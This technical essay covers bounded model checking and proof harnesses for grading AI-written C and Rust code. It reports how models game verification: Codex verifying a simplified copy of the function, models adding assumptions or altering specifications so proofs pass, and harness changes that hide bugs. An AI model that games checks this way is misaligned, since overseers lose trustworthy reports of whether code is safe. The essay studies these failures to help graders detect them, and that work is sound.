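```c
void clear_records(uint8_t *dst) {
    size_t n = record_count();
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; i++) dst[i] = 0;    // should be i < n
}
```

Suppose that in the full program `record_count()` returns at most 10, and every caller passes a buffer of at least ten bytes. With ten records and a ten-byte buffer, the function writes to `dst[10]`, one byte past the end. This CBMC harness exposes the error:

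```c
 1  size_t nondet_size_t(void);            // no body: any value
 2
 3  size_t record_count(void) {            // stand-in
 4      size_t n = nondet_size_t();
 5      __CPROVER_assume(n <= 10);
 6      return n;
 7  }
 8
 9  void harness(void) {
10      size_t size = nondet_size_t();
11      __CPROVER_assume(size >= 10 && size <= 64);
12      uint8_t *dst = malloc(size);
13      __CPROVER_assume(dst != NULL);
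14      clear_records(dst);
15  }
```

Line 1 declares a function without a body, so CBMC treats its result as any possible value. Lines 3–7 replace the real `record_count()`, which might read from a device that CBMC cannot model, with a stand-in that returns any number up to 10. Lines 10 and 11 choose an arbitrary buffer size from 10 to 64 bytes. Line 12 allocates the buffer, line 13 excludes the case where the allocation fails, and line 14 calls the function being checked. The user sets the loop bound separately in CBMC's options, and here it must allow 11 passes. CBMC adds the memory checks itself, so the harness needs no assertions.

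A Kani harness has the same parts. It creates arbitrary values with `kani::any()`, restricts them with `kani::assume`, and sets the loop bound in an annotation above the harness.

CBMC finds the error with a size of 10 and a count of 10. Any one of these changes would make the same faulty function pass:

| Change to the harness | Why the error disappears |
|---|---|
| Line 5 requires `n < 10` | The stand-in never returns 10 |
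| Line 11 requires `size >= 11` | `dst[10]` is always inside the buffer |
| Loop bound of 1, unwinding assertions off | CBMC never reaches the eleventh write |
| An extra line requires `size < 10` | No buffer size satisfies both this and line 11 |

The extra line is the most damaging because it leaves no inputs. Each assumption adds a condition to the formula the solver uses to look for a violation. If no input meets all the conditions, the formula has no solution, so even a check that 1 equals 2 would succeed if it came after the assumptions. This is vacuous verification, a successful verdict that holds because the assumptions exclude the executions that matter or because nothing was checked. With the other three changes, CBMC still checks many inputs, but the changes hide the one case that goes wrong.

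The user also chooses which generic checks to run. In Kolyakov and colleagues' survey of open-source practice, nearly all projects ran their tool's default checks, but only two of the 12 C projects turned on the check for memory leaks.

### Harnesses in 24 projects

That survey, from November 2026, covers 1,320 CBMC artifacts and 685 Kani artifacts, each consisting of a harness with its settings and any contracts. The median harness is seven lines long. Input assumptions appear in 63% of the artifacts, usually only one per artifact. Explicit loop bounds appear in 54%, and the median of each artifact's largest bound is two. A bound of two may be enough if the harness limits a list to one element, but the pass then applies only to one-element lists. Stand-ins appear in 45% of the C artifacts and 5% of the Rust artifacts.

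Nearly all the artifacts (97.2%) completed, most in under a second. None reported a violation of a checked property, and two failed only because their loop bounds were too small. The median artifact covered 98% of the lines it could reach.

These figures describe only the code that someone chose to check. The projects contain between 35 and 12,570 functions, and their harnesses cover between 1 and 264 of them. Small libraries often have nearly every function covered, but the share covered falls steeply as projects grow (rank correlation −0.85). "Verified with Kani" can therefore mean that almost all of a small library was checked, or only a tiny part of a database.

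### Thirty-five faulty harnesses

Kolyakov and colleagues used a language model to look for harnesses whose conditions did not express what their writers apparently meant, and one of the researchers reviewed each case. They confirmed errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects:

| Error | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Saves a pointer to the old data instead of a copy, then compares the data with itself | 8 |
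| Operators apply in the wrong order | 5 |
| Assigns a value instead of testing for equality | 3 |
| Compares the wrong expression | 3 |
| Uses the wrong operator to test whether a value belongs to a set of constants | 2 |
| Checks the unchanged original instead of the modified copies | 1 |
| States the wrong range for a result | 1 |
| States a condition on a true-or-false result that always holds | 1 |
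| Restricts the inputs wrongly, excluding ordinary cases or failing to isolate the ones that should panic | 8 |
| Contains contradictory or ineffective conditions, so that some assertions are never really tested | 3 |

An example of the operator error comes from s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The writer wanted to combine two bytes and compare the result with `*dest`. In C, `==` binds more tightly than `|`, so the program compares only `lo` with `*dest`, then ORs the result with the shifted `hi`. If `hi` is not zero, the assertion holds for any value of `*dest`.

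An input restriction went wrong in x86_64, a Rust library for low-level access to processors of that type. With the names shortened, the harness contains these lines, where `A` and `B` are different addresses:

```rust
let p = addr != A || addr != B;
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

No address can equal both `A` and `B`, so `p` is always true. The project uses one proof for inputs that should panic and another for ordinary inputs. In the ordinary proof, `panic_mode` is false, so the assumption excludes every input and Kani checks nothing.

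The pointer, operator and input-restriction errors together affect 21 harnesses in four projects, and all 21 still verified successfully. So did 34 of the full 35 harnesses, which means the verification results gave almost no warning that anything was wrong.

The first eight rows of the table, covering 24 harnesses, concern project-specific assertions, which a grader that uses only generic checks doesn't need. The remaining 11 harnesses concern which inputs or assertions the tool examines, and such mistakes can undermine a memory-safety check just as easily. The researchers also found eight low-coverage artifacts in which execution ended before reaching the intended assertions.

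Thirty-five out of 2,005 is under 2%, though the search may have missed some. People with no reason to deceive anyone wrote most of these harnesses, in projects that made the effort to use formal verification. The rate could be much higher when a model writes the harness and is rewarded if the check passes.

### Automatic harnesses for the Rust standard library

One way to avoid bad assumptions is to make none. Cook, Delmas and colleagues, in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, describe a tool called Autoharness that generates a harness from a function's argument types. For a function that shifts the bits of a number, the harness amounts to this:

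```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_wrapping_shl() {
    let value: u32 = kani::any();
    let shift: u32 = kani::any();
    let _ = value.wrapping_shl(shift);
}
```

Autoharness adds assumptions only if the function has a contract, a written statement of what must hold before and after a call. It generated 16,748 harnesses, compared with the 725 Kani harnesses that contributors to the project had written by hand in fifteen months.

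| Outcome | Functions |
|---|---|
| Verified | 11,970 |
| Harness generated, verification failed | 4,778 |
| Skipped | 17,207 |
| Total | 33,955 |

About 35% of the library's functions passed, meaning that Kani found none of the errors it checks for. The tool skipped more than half, mainly because they are generic (written to work with many types) or take arguments for which Kani cannot create arbitrary values. The failures came from time-outs, unsupported features and missing models of built-in operations.

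Unrestricted inputs can also cause false alarms. Rust's `Duration` type stores a nanosecond count that should always be below one billion, but an automatically created value may break that rule. A function that relies on the rule can fail on an input no proper caller would construct. The project labels such failures "needs contract" instead of treating them as bugs. A grader that counted them as defects would repeat the problem described in the previous section.

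Most of the passes (10,194) are for safe functions, where the compiler already prevents most memory errors unless the function calls unsafe code. The hardest passes to interpret are for 622 functions that are marked unsafe and have no contract. Their developers considered them dangerous under some conditions, yet Kani found no error on any input. A reviewer has to determine whether each one is harmless as far as Kani's checks go or dangerous in a way Kani does not detect, such as violating Rust's rules on pointers that share memory.

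The project found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library, which years of testing had already covered. Kani also does not verify termination.

Existing tests can supply more realistic situations. *HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a language model to turn tests into Kani harnesses by replacing the constants with arbitrary values and removing the assertions about results. From 494 tests in nine Rust libraries, the system extracted 294 ways of calling functions and produced a compiling harness for each. Autoharness could handle only 41% of those 294. The new harnesses exposed six real memory-safety bugs. When repairing a harness, the model sometimes made up types or functions just to get it to compile, so the system protects certain parts of the harness from changes and checks for made-up code.

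### AutoSOUP: testing each assumption against the callers

Harnesses for C functions usually need assumptions, because a pointer's type does not specify how much memory it points to. AutoSOUP, a system that builds CBMC harnesses with a language model, adds assumptions only in response to reported errors. It starts with the file that contains the target function, simple stand-ins for everything outside that file, and loop bounds of 1. It then includes more code if the time limit allows, and raises the bounds where a loop could affect a memory check.

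At this stage many checks fail because the inputs are too permissive. For each failure, the model proposes an assumption that would remove it. AutoSOUP accepts the assumption only if the harness still covers as much code and runs as many checks as before. It then examines the function's callers in the real program and keeps the assumption if they always satisfy it. If a caller can violate the assumption without causing the error, the model weakens it. If the violation can cause the error, AutoSOUP reports a bug.

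Assumptions greatly affect how many checks pass. Before AutoSOUP added them, an average of 413 out of 580 checks per harness succeeded, and afterwards 532 out of 539 did. Without comparing the assumptions against callers, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from removing false alarms and how much from hiding bugs.

The researchers tested AutoSOUP on 57 functions from three embedded operating systems, into which they had reintroduced 60 known vulnerabilities. For comparison, they gave the coding agent Codex the same goal and success criteria but no method. Both used the model GPT-5.3-Codex.

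| | AutoSOUP | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harnesses that compiled and checked the right function | 93% | 31.6% |
| Known vulnerabilities exposed | 40 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Average lines covered | 109 of 126 | 58 of 133 |
| Average checks reported as successful | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| Average cost | $3.00 | $0.80 |

When Codex could not get the real function to compile or verify, it often wrote a simplified copy and verified that instead. In other cases it restricted the inputs too much. Inaccurate assumptions or stand-ins account for 14 of the 43 vulnerabilities it missed.

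Codex's harnesses covered less than half of the code, yet a higher share of their checks succeeded, because CBMC counts a check as successful if no execution reaches it. These percentages are averages over each system's successful runs, which involve different functions, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a grader that scored harnesses by their share of successful checks would have ranked the weaker ones higher.

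AutoSOUP still missed 20 vulnerabilities, a third of the total. Six of them could not be triggered in the surrounding program, but others were missed because too little code was in scope, compilation failed, or CBMC reached its limits. A pass from AutoSOUP is good evidence that a function is safe, but falls well short of proving it safe in every program.

### KaPilot: specifications that pass and specifications that are right

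*KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write contracts for unsafe Rust functions. The model writes each contract from the function's documentation, without seeing the code. The documentation usually states what callers have to guarantee, whereas a model that sees the code tends to describe what the code does, including its mistakes.

With GPT-5, KaPilot produced contracts that Kani could verify for 48 of 54 standard-library functions (88.9%) and 50 of 70 functions from other libraries (71.4%). Experts had already written contracts for the 54 standard-library functions, so two of the researchers compared KaPilot's contracts with them by hand. Only 31 of KaPilot's contracts (57.4% of the 54) were as good as the experts' or better. The other 17 that Kani verified, about a third of the 48, were incomplete or vacuous. The 70 functions from other libraries had no expert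 contracts for comparison, so their 50 verified contracts may include a similar share of inadequate ones.

One of the paper's examples, `as_flattened`, turns a list of equal-sized arrays into a single list. If the elements take up no memory, the total length could overflow, which the documentation rules out. The model's first contract required that the elements take up no memory *and* that the length not overflow. This excluded every ordinary type, such as integers, so the check was vacuous for those types. The corrected version requires that the elements take up some memory *or* that the length not overflow.

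### Models that assume what they should prove

The models may simply have made mistakes in these cases. But *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that models asked to produce proofs, especially smaller ones, sometimes assume what they should prove or change the specification. The verifier then reports success without checking the intended claim. The researchers' pipeline compares each specification with the original and rejects proofs that add assumptions. They found that training without this filter made the behavior worse.

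Some unproved assumptions are legitimate, especially in unfinished work, as long as they are visible. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to help verify a linked list in Rust, and tracked the number of assumptions as it fell from 75 to 11. The verification tool reported no errors in the final version, but the paper lists the remaining 11 assumptions as a gap in the proof. A grader could also report both the number of errors and the number of unproved assumptions.

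### Detecting a weak harness

A reachability probe makes the tool search for an execution that reaches a given point, optionally with a given condition holding there. Kani's *Cover statement* illustrates this with a harness that assumes a length below 5 and then fills a list of that length. The statement `kani::cover!(v.len() == 5)` checks whether the list can have five elements. Kani finds that it cannot, so the user learns that the assumption is too strict.

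KaPilot uses a variant that needs no knowledge of the function. It adds an always-false condition to the end of the contract and runs Kani again. Verification must fail if any execution reaches that condition, so if it still succeeds, none did and the original pass was vacuous. KaPilot caught its mistake in `as_flattened` this way. Verifiers for other languages can run a similar test automatically. *Rule Sanity Checks*, in the manual for Certora's blockchain program verifier, gives the example of a rule that requires both `x > 2` and `x < 1`, which the tool would flag as vacuous.

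A coverage report shows which lines the harness exercised, so it can reveal that a harness skips part of the function. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* describes a counterpart for deductive verifiers, which do not follow individual executions. This method uses the part of the formula that the solver needed for the proof. If the proof did not depend on a piece of code, the specification may not constrain that code, or the assumptions may contradict each other.

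Neither method would catch the faulty stand-in for `record_count()` that never returns 10, because some executions still finish normally and every line of `clear_records` runs. A probe for `n == 10` would expose the problem, but someone has to know that 10 matters to write it.

Mutation can find such a gap without that knowledge. The grader damages the code and checks whether the tool reports an error. Suppose `clear_records` were correct, with `i < n`, and the grader changed it to `i <= n`. With the faulty stand-in, the damaged version would still pass, which would show that the harness is too narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary mutation works poorly for safety checks, because most random changes alter a function's result without causing a memory error or a panic. The grader should therefore choose changes that affect safety, such as removing a bounds check or letting an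 index go one step further.

The grader can also freeze the harness by storing it, along with the stand-ins, loop bounds and tool options, before the model writes any code, and using these copies for the check. If the model must also submit a harness, the grader compares it with the stored version and rejects any unexplained difference. It should also reject assumptions placed in the code under test, since they would have the same effect as assumptions in the harness. Freezing prevents later tampering but doesn't correct a harness that was wrong from the start, so it works best after the probes and mutations. If new code needs more loop passes than the stored bound allows, an unwinding assertion will detect this, and the grader should then raise the bound instead of recording a defect.

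Finally, the grader should treat a run as inconclusive if the tool reached no checks. This can happen because the assumptions exclude everything or because the code contains nothing to check, like the function in the first section that always returns 0. But a model can get around this rule by adding one pointless array access, so the grader still needs functional tests.

### Who should write the harness

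A programmer who wants to find bugs can write good harnesses for their own code, as Hifitime's developer did in the case Delmas and colleagues describe. But a model graded on its code has an incentive to write a narrower harness, because that raises its score. The harness should therefore come from the grader, or from a separate person or model that works from the documentation and gains nothing from a pass.

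The code's author often knows best which inputs the function expects, and can still propose assumptions, but the grader should test each one as a claim about the callers. AutoSOUP does this by examining the callers' code. Kani can do it if the assumption is part of the function's contract, by checking at every call that the caller meets the condition, as Cook and colleagues explain. If the author assumes something that a caller doesn't guarantee, that caller's check will fail.

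A function that receives data from outside the program has no callers to check the harness's assumptions against. The permitted inputs are then part of the functional specification, as with the contest programs in VulBench-CPP, and the model under evaluation should not choose them.

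## VibeOS and Claude's C Compiler: model checking AI-written systems code

In a complete program, most functions have callers, and the callers' code shows which inputs a function receives. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, use this information to check whole programs that have no specification. In their system, BMC-Agent, a language model proposes the harnesses and assumptions, and CBMC or Kani checks the code. They tested it on two largely AI-written programs.

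VibeOS is an operating system for ARM processors, with about 15,000 lines of C. It boots on a Raspberry Pi, browses the web and runs the game DOOM, according to its developer's account, *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code*. Claude's C Compiler is written in Rust. According to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 Claude agents wrote it in two weeks for just under $20,000. It can build the Linux kernel and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Sun and colleagues put its length at about 50,000 lines and Carlini at 100,000, so error rates per line from different papers are hard to compare.

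### From a counterexample to a caller

BMC-Agent checks functions separately because a single formula for a whole operating system would be too large to solve. The paper explains the method with a packet parser, in which a small helper reads four bytes without checking that they exist. In outline:

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    return ((uint32_t)p[0] << 24) | ((uint32_t)p[1] << 16)
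         | ((uint32_t)p[2] << 8)  |  (uint32_t)p[3];
}
```

When CBMC checks this function alone, it assumes `p` could be any pointer, so it reports an error for a three-byte buffer, where `p[3]` is out of bounds. This may not be a bug, because programmers often leave the length check to the caller so that the program makes it once per packet instead of once per read. The helper then has an implicit contract, a condition it relies on but neither states nor checks. Here, at least four bytes must be readable at `p`. The language model proposes this condition as a precondition, the part of a contract that callers must satisfy.

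Whether the helper is safe now depends on the callers. Suppose there are two:

```c
int parse_header(const uint8_t *packet, size_t len) {
    if (len < 4) return -1;
    return handle(read_u32(packet));
}

int parse_trailer(const uint8_t *packet, size_t len) {
    if (len < 4) return -1;
    return handle(read_u32(packet + len - 2));    // should be len - 4
}
```

BMC-Agent gives each caller arbitrary inputs and asserts that the precondition holds at the call. `parse_header` always satisfies it. `parse_trailer` makes the same length check but then reads four bytes starting two bytes before the end, so the assertion fails and reveals a real out-of-bounds read.

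A caller may itself be an internal function that never receives the bad input, so BMC-Agent follows the calls back towards an entry point, such as a system call. It checks each call separately, so it can accept a chain of calls that no single run could make. For example, one function might pass on short packets only in test mode, while the next calls the helper only outside test mode. The language model therefore also writes a program that starts at the entry point and tries to trigger the error, and BMC-Agent compiles and runs it.

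Even a crash in that program does not prove that the deployed system could reach the same state. In libxml2, an XML library, one such program crashed because it had set up a buffer in which one of two related pointers was null and the other was not. All the library code that clears the first pointer also clears the second, so no caller could produce that buffer. In the last step, which Sun and colleagues call the realism audit, a language model reads the source and judges whether the deployed system could reach the state.

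### Reachable and latent bugs

A bug is reachable if some input to the current program can trigger it, and latent if it needs a caller that does not exist yet. If `parse_header` were the only caller, the missing check in `read_u32` would be latent. Adding `parse_trailer` makes it reachable.

VibeOS has a reachable bug in `vfs_lookup`, which finds a file from its path. The function splits the path at each slash and stores the parts in an array with 32 entries, but never checks how many parts there are. If a path has 33 one-letter names, the function writes past the end of the array. Such a path needs only 66 characters, under the system's limit of 256, and any program that opens a file can supply it.

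The font reader in VibeOS is harder to classify. One of its functions trusts a size that comes from the font file, and BMC-Agent's test program crashed it with a null data pointer and a size of about a billion bytes. VibeOS loads its font from its own disk at boot, so an attacker would first have to replace that file. An appendix to the paper lists 16 findings that need a crafted font, but Sun and colleagues do not count any font function as confirmed in their main results. The font code also comes from an open-source library, stb_truetype, so its faults are not evidence about AI-written code.

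Latent bugs may matter more when AI agents maintain a program. In Carlini's project, each agent started with no memory of earlier sessions, and new features frequently broke existing functions. Such an agent can easily add a caller that breaks an unwritten rule.

### Preconditions that hide bugs

If BMC-Agent had accepted the four-byte precondition without examining `parse_trailer`, CBMC would have passed the helper, because the precondition excludes short buffers. The out-of-bounds read would have stayed in the program. CBMC cannot detect this by itself because the formula it solves for the helper does not include the callers.

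Sun and colleagues therefore define when a new precondition is admissible:

- It excludes the counterexample that prompted it.
- It still allows some inputs.
- It excludes no other counterexample, unless BMC-Agent has already rejected that one as spurious.
- No observed caller can violate it.

They prove that an admissible precondition never removes a counterexample that the real program can produce through an observed caller. No caller can violate such a precondition, so every input a caller can supply remains in the analysis. A similar rule covers the stand-ins for functions that the target calls.

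BMC-Agent only approximates this definition. It does not enforce the third condition, because a new precondition may exclude counterexamples that CBMC never listed. The guarantee depends only on the last condition, which the solver checks at the call sites BMC-Agent has found. Those checks have their own loop bounds, and BMC-Agent could miss a call made through a function pointer. Over 611 rounds of refinement on VibeOS, BMC-Agent rejected 95 proposed changes, some of which could have hidden real bugs if accepted.

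### Results on VibeOS

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Functions checked | 600 |
| Harnesses that compiled | 599 |
| Counterexamples | 3,670 |
| Groups of related counterexamples | 785 |
| Separate problems sent to the realism audit | 161 |
| Candidates reported | 43 |
| Bugs confirmed by reading the source | 21, in 13 functions |

The run took 14.1 hours of computing time. Sun and colleagues logged the cost of 43% of the language model calls and estimate the total at about $90, or $0.15 per function. At that rate, checking the 4,957 functions that another team counted in Claude's C Compiler would cost about $740, a small addition to the $20,000 spent on writing it. These estimates exclude the time people need to review the candidates.

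A solver produced every counterexample, but the cut from 161 problems to 43 depended largely on a language model's judgement. The total therefore omits any real bugs the model dismissed. About half of the problems it kept were not confirmed as bugs.

The number of bugs BMC-Agent finds also depends on its configuration. In a trial on 47 functions, the full system found 11 of the confirmed bugs. With fixed CBMC settings instead of settings chosen for each function, it found two. Without the realism audit, it found one, because the audit also guides the repair of faulty assumptions. Comparing two programs by their bug counts therefore requires the same version and configuration of BMC-Agent for both.

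### FM-Agent and intended behaviour

*FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that tries to work out what each function is meant to do. A language model writes a specification in ordinary language, then reasons through the code to check whether it complies. This can miss bugs and raise false alarms, and the authors do not claim otherwise. To reduce false alarms, FM-Agent writes tests for each suspected bug and reports the bug only if a test triggers it within a set number of attempts.

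One example is the function in Claude's C Compiler that recognises C keywords. To save time, it first rejects any word that does not begin with one of 16 characters. The letter `n` is not among them, so the compiler rejects the keyword `nullptr`. When Claude wrote a specification from the function's code, it copied the mistake. FM-Agent also uses the function's callers and the C standard, so its specification included the missing keyword and exposed the bug. The function does not panic or access invalid memory, so it would pass a generic check.

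Sun and colleagues ran both systems on VibeOS and reviewed the results by hand:

| | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 120 | 43 |
| Confirmed bugs | 20 | 21 |
| Functions with a confirmed bug | 20 | 13 |
| Numeric errors, such as overflow or truncation | 11 | 13 |
| Out-of-bounds accesses and invalid pointers | 2 | 7 |
| Violations of interface contracts or ordering | 6 | 0 |
| Errors in handling a packet format | 1 | 1 |

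BMC-Agent's candidate bugs were real 49% of the time, compared with 17% for FM-Agent's. But the reviewers had built BMC-Agent, and they say the available version of FM-Agent had no equivalent step for replaying errors on the target. Ding and colleagues reported 23 bugs in VibeOS from their own run, all after testing. Those tests relied on specifications that FM-Agent had inferred, because VibeOS has no reference implementation to compare against.

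The six contract violations are the most important difference for a grader. For example, the function `virtio_sound_play_pcm` sends sound to an audio device and returns 0, meaning success, even if the transfer fails partway through. The function finishes, and its memory accesses can all be valid. It is wrong only because a caller will believe that the whole sound was played, and a tool cannot detect that error without a statement of what the return value means.

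Of the 23 VibeOS bugs that Ding and colleagues list, four corrupt memory or overflow the stack and two cause infinite loops. Most of the others are logic errors or wrong return values. For instance, one network function fails immediately for any timeout under 10 milliseconds because integer division rounds its loop count down to zero.

BMC-Agent also missed bugs of the kinds it is best at finding. FM-Agent's confirmed bugs include numeric, memory and packet errors in 14 functions, and BMC-Agent confirmed a bug in only four of them. In the run used for the comparison, it confirmed no bug in `vfs_lookup`, one of the 14, although an earlier configuration had flagged that function.

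This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many faulty functions there are. If BMC-Agent catches 4 in every 14, its 13 functions suggest a total of about

13 × 14/4 ≈ 45.

The estimate assumes that the two systems find bugs independently and that all bugs are equally easy to find, and neither assumption is quite true. With only four functions in common, the real number could be far from 45, but it is probably still well above the 23 the two systems found together in these categories.

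### Results on Claude's C Compiler

Sun and colleagues count seven confirmed defects in the compiler in their main results, but an appendix lists 25. Twenty-four of those are possible panics, mostly in small public functions that read or write bytes at a given position without checking that the position is valid. Every existing caller passes a valid position.

The appendix classifies the 24 as real bugs under a "security" setting, which assumes an attacker can call any public function with any arguments, and as latent under the other settings. It also says a crafted input file could crash the compiler through these functions, but this contradicts the finding that every caller stays within bounds. An attack would need a new caller, such as another program that uses the compiler's code as a library.

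The remaining bug is in a function that rounds a number up to a multiple of another. It amounts to this:

```rust
fn align_up(offset: usize, align: usize) -> usize {
    match offset.checked_add(align - 1) {
        Some(sum) => sum / align * align,
        None => offset,                 // overflow: not rounded at all
    }
}
```

The AI system that wrote this function used `checked_add` to avoid a panic on overflow, but the function then returns a wrong answer. For the largest 64-bit number and an `align` of 8, the result leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. A check that looks only for panics would pass this function. BMC-Agent found the error because the language model had also specified that the result must be a multiple of `align`. No real file is large enough to trigger the error, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who rewards code for not panicking.

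The appendix reports no logic errors in the parser, code generator or other central parts of the compiler, within the scope of the analysis. Other methods found many. Regehr (2026) cites tests in which the compiler incorrectly translated 14 of 101 random programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. Ding and colleagues report 339 bugs, of which 111 produce incorrect code in the compiler's internal representation, 68 make the compiled program produce wrong output, and only 14 are listed as crashes or hangs during compilation.

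Those 14 are also evidence that some generic failures are reachable, since FM-Agent confirmed its bugs by compiling C programs. The compiler's current code cannot trigger any of the 24 panics in BMC-Agent's appendix. A grader that used the appendix's results would penalise the compiler for problems its users cannot encounter, and would miss reachable crashes and most of the cases where the compiler produces a wrong program.

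### Linux drivers and mature libraries

BMC-Agent can find contract violations when it has suitable properties to check. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues had proposed from its findings. Six concern drivers that shut down clocks or other resources even though the device had failed to suspend. Most of the others concern power management or clocks that failed to start. These are mistakes in how a driver interacts with the rest of the system, much like the six bugs that only FM-Agent confirmed in VibeOS. One rule can apply to many Linux drivers because they share conventions for power management, but a newly generated program may have no such conventions.

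The team also confirmed 68 defects in 11 other projects, including the seven in Claude's C Compiler. Of the 68, 32 are in u-boot, a program that starts an operating system, and several of those require an attacker to supply a storage device. Two are in jq, a widely used tool for processing data, whose maintainers published security advisories and fixed both. Fifty-one of the 68 are in projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes continuously, although u-boot joined the service only in 2026.

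Many functions in mature libraries came out clean, including 15 of 24 in one OpenSSL file, checked with a loop bound of 10, and all 54 in a libxml2 file that compiles search patterns. In the appendix, "clean" means that a function completed the process without a finding rated realistic in the audit, so CBMC may have reported counterexamples for it that the language model then dismissed. In another libxml2 file, CBMC produced 127 counterexamples and the team confirmed no bugs. That result may well be right for such heavily tested code, but it is weaker evidence than a proof.

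### Scoring a generated program

The simplest score for a program is the number of confirmed bugs, which for VibeOS is 21, or 1.4 per 1,000 lines. This count is useful to a developer who wants to fix the bugs, but it is a weak measure of quality because a less thorough search makes the same program look better. Counting functions without a confirmed bug is worse. VibeOS would score 587 out of 600, or 98%, although FM-Agent confirmed bugs in 16 of those functions.

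A better score would also report how many functions the solver proved safe and how many it left undecided. The published stage counts for VibeOS include neither number, so they do not give a range for the true share of safe functions. Undecided functions can contain errors. On 29 Linux driver tasks from SV-COMP, each with a known reachable error, BMC-Agent found the error in 18 and left 11 undecided. CBMC alone found it in 10.

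A function should count as proved only if the solver found no counterexample, its unwinding assertions held, and every caller satisfied its preconditions. The stand-ins must also allow everything the real functions can do. Otherwise, checking each function separately does not show that the whole program is safe. A failed unwinding assertion should count as undecided, but the appendix lists one, for a loop checked up to four iterations, among its VibeOS findings.

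Graders should count latent bugs separately. The appendix lists 25 bugs in Claude's C Compiler under the security setting and one under the others, for the same code. The security setting is reasonable for a library that strangers will call. For a finished program, the grader should start from the inputs the program accepts, such as files and network packets, and report latent bugs as maintenance risks.

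The choice also affects what a model learns if the score becomes a training reward. Under the security setting, a model could remove most of the compiler's findings by making the helper functions private, which changes nothing for users. A score based on the share of functions proved would reward splitting off many functions that are trivial to prove. Weighting functions by length would reduce that incentive but reward padding. None of these scores would penalise a sound driver that reports success after a failure.

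## Panic-freedom in Rust and the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that passes traffic between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, most of its core traffic stopped for about three hours because a Rust program panicked on faulty data. An older program received the same data and kept running, but produced wrong results. The disagreement over panic-freedom as a grading target is mainly about which of these failures is worse.

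Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a configuration file used by its bot-detection system. In that system, a machine-learning model gives each request a score that indicates whether it came from a bot, and customers can use the score to block bots. The file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model considers. Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes and sends it to all its machines. On the day of the outage, a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to the file.

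The proxy, the program that handles each request, reserves memory for up to 200 features and normally uses about 60. The faulty file contained more than 200, which caused an error. In outline, the code did this:

```rust
let features = read_features(&file).unwrap();
```

Here `read_features` returns a `Result`, Rust's type for either a value or an error. `unwrap()` extracts the value, or panics if there is an error. The proxy panicked, and visitors saw an error page.

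Some customers were still on an older proxy, which reported no error but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away many genuine visitors, while those who did not use it noticed nothing.

The silent error did less harm in this case. Engineers reduced the damage during the outage by moving two internal services back to the older proxy. That remedy would have worked poorly for a service that relied on the bot score.

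A panic is easier to notice than a wrong number, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors. But the database produced both good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers first suspected an attack. It took them more than two hours to become confident that the file was the cause.

### What makes a Rust program panic

| Source | Example | Debug build | Default release build |
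|---|---|---|---|
| Index out of range | `v[99]` on a three-element list | panic | panic |
| Unwrapping an error or a missing value | `"abc".parse::<i32>().unwrap()` | panic | panic |
| Division by zero | `10 / n` when `n` is 0 | panic | panic |
| Failed assertion | `assert!(n > 0)` when `n` is 0 | panic | panic |
| Failed debug assertion | `debug_assert!(n > 0)` when `n` is 0 | panic | ignored |
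| Integer overflow | `x + 1` when `x` has the largest value | panic | wraps around |

Because of the last row, a program can be free of panics in its release build and still produce wrong results. Kani reports overflow as an error by default, and so does Prusti, according to Prusti's *Basic Usage*. SeaBMC, a bounded model checker from the University of Waterloo, analyses the Rust compiler's output, so it can find an overflow panic only if that output contains the overflow check.

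### Proving that a function cannot panic

This version of the function from the first section returns the largest element of a list by keeping track of its position:

```rust
fn largest(v: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut best = 0;                   // position of the largest so far
    let mut i = 1;
    while i < v.len() {
        if v[i] > v[best] { best = i; }
        i += 1;
    }
    v[best]
}
```

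It panics on an empty list, where `v[0]` does not exist. A Kani harness can check it on every list of up to four integers:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(4)]
fn check_largest() {
    let a: [i32; 4] = kani::any();
    let n: usize = kani::any();
    kani::assume(n <= 4);
    largest(&a[..n]);                   // the first n elements
}
```

Kani translates each possible panic into an assertion, searches for inputs that violate one, and finds `n = 0`. If the harness also assumes `n >= 1`, the check passes for all lists of one to four elements. Checking longer lists requires a larger array and a larger loop bound.

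Prusti can cover lists of any length, but it needs annotations:

```rust
#[requires(v.len() > 0)]
fn largest(v: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut best = 0;
    let mut i = 1;
    while i < v.len() {
        body_invariant!(best < i && i < v.len());
        if v[i] > v[best] { best = i; }
        i += 1;
    }
    v[best]
}
```

The first line is a precondition, which Prusti checks wherever the program calls the function. The loop invariant holds on the first pass because `best` is 0, `i` is 1, and the loop condition guarantees that `i` is less than the length. Each pass either leaves `best` alone or sets it to `i`, and then increases `i`, so `best` stays smaller than `i`. If the loop continues, its condition again guarantees that `i` is in range, so both indexes are valid on every pass. When the loop ends, `best` is still a valid index, so the final access is valid too.

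Without the invariant, Prusti would report a possible panic in correct code. Prusti's *Absence of panics* explains that the tool reports an error unless it can prove that the program never reaches the panic. As with Verus, an error does not prove that the code has a defect, whereas a Kani counterexample at least comes with an input to try. According to Prusti's *Verification Features*, the tool by default verifies only executions that terminate, so a function that runs forever can pass.

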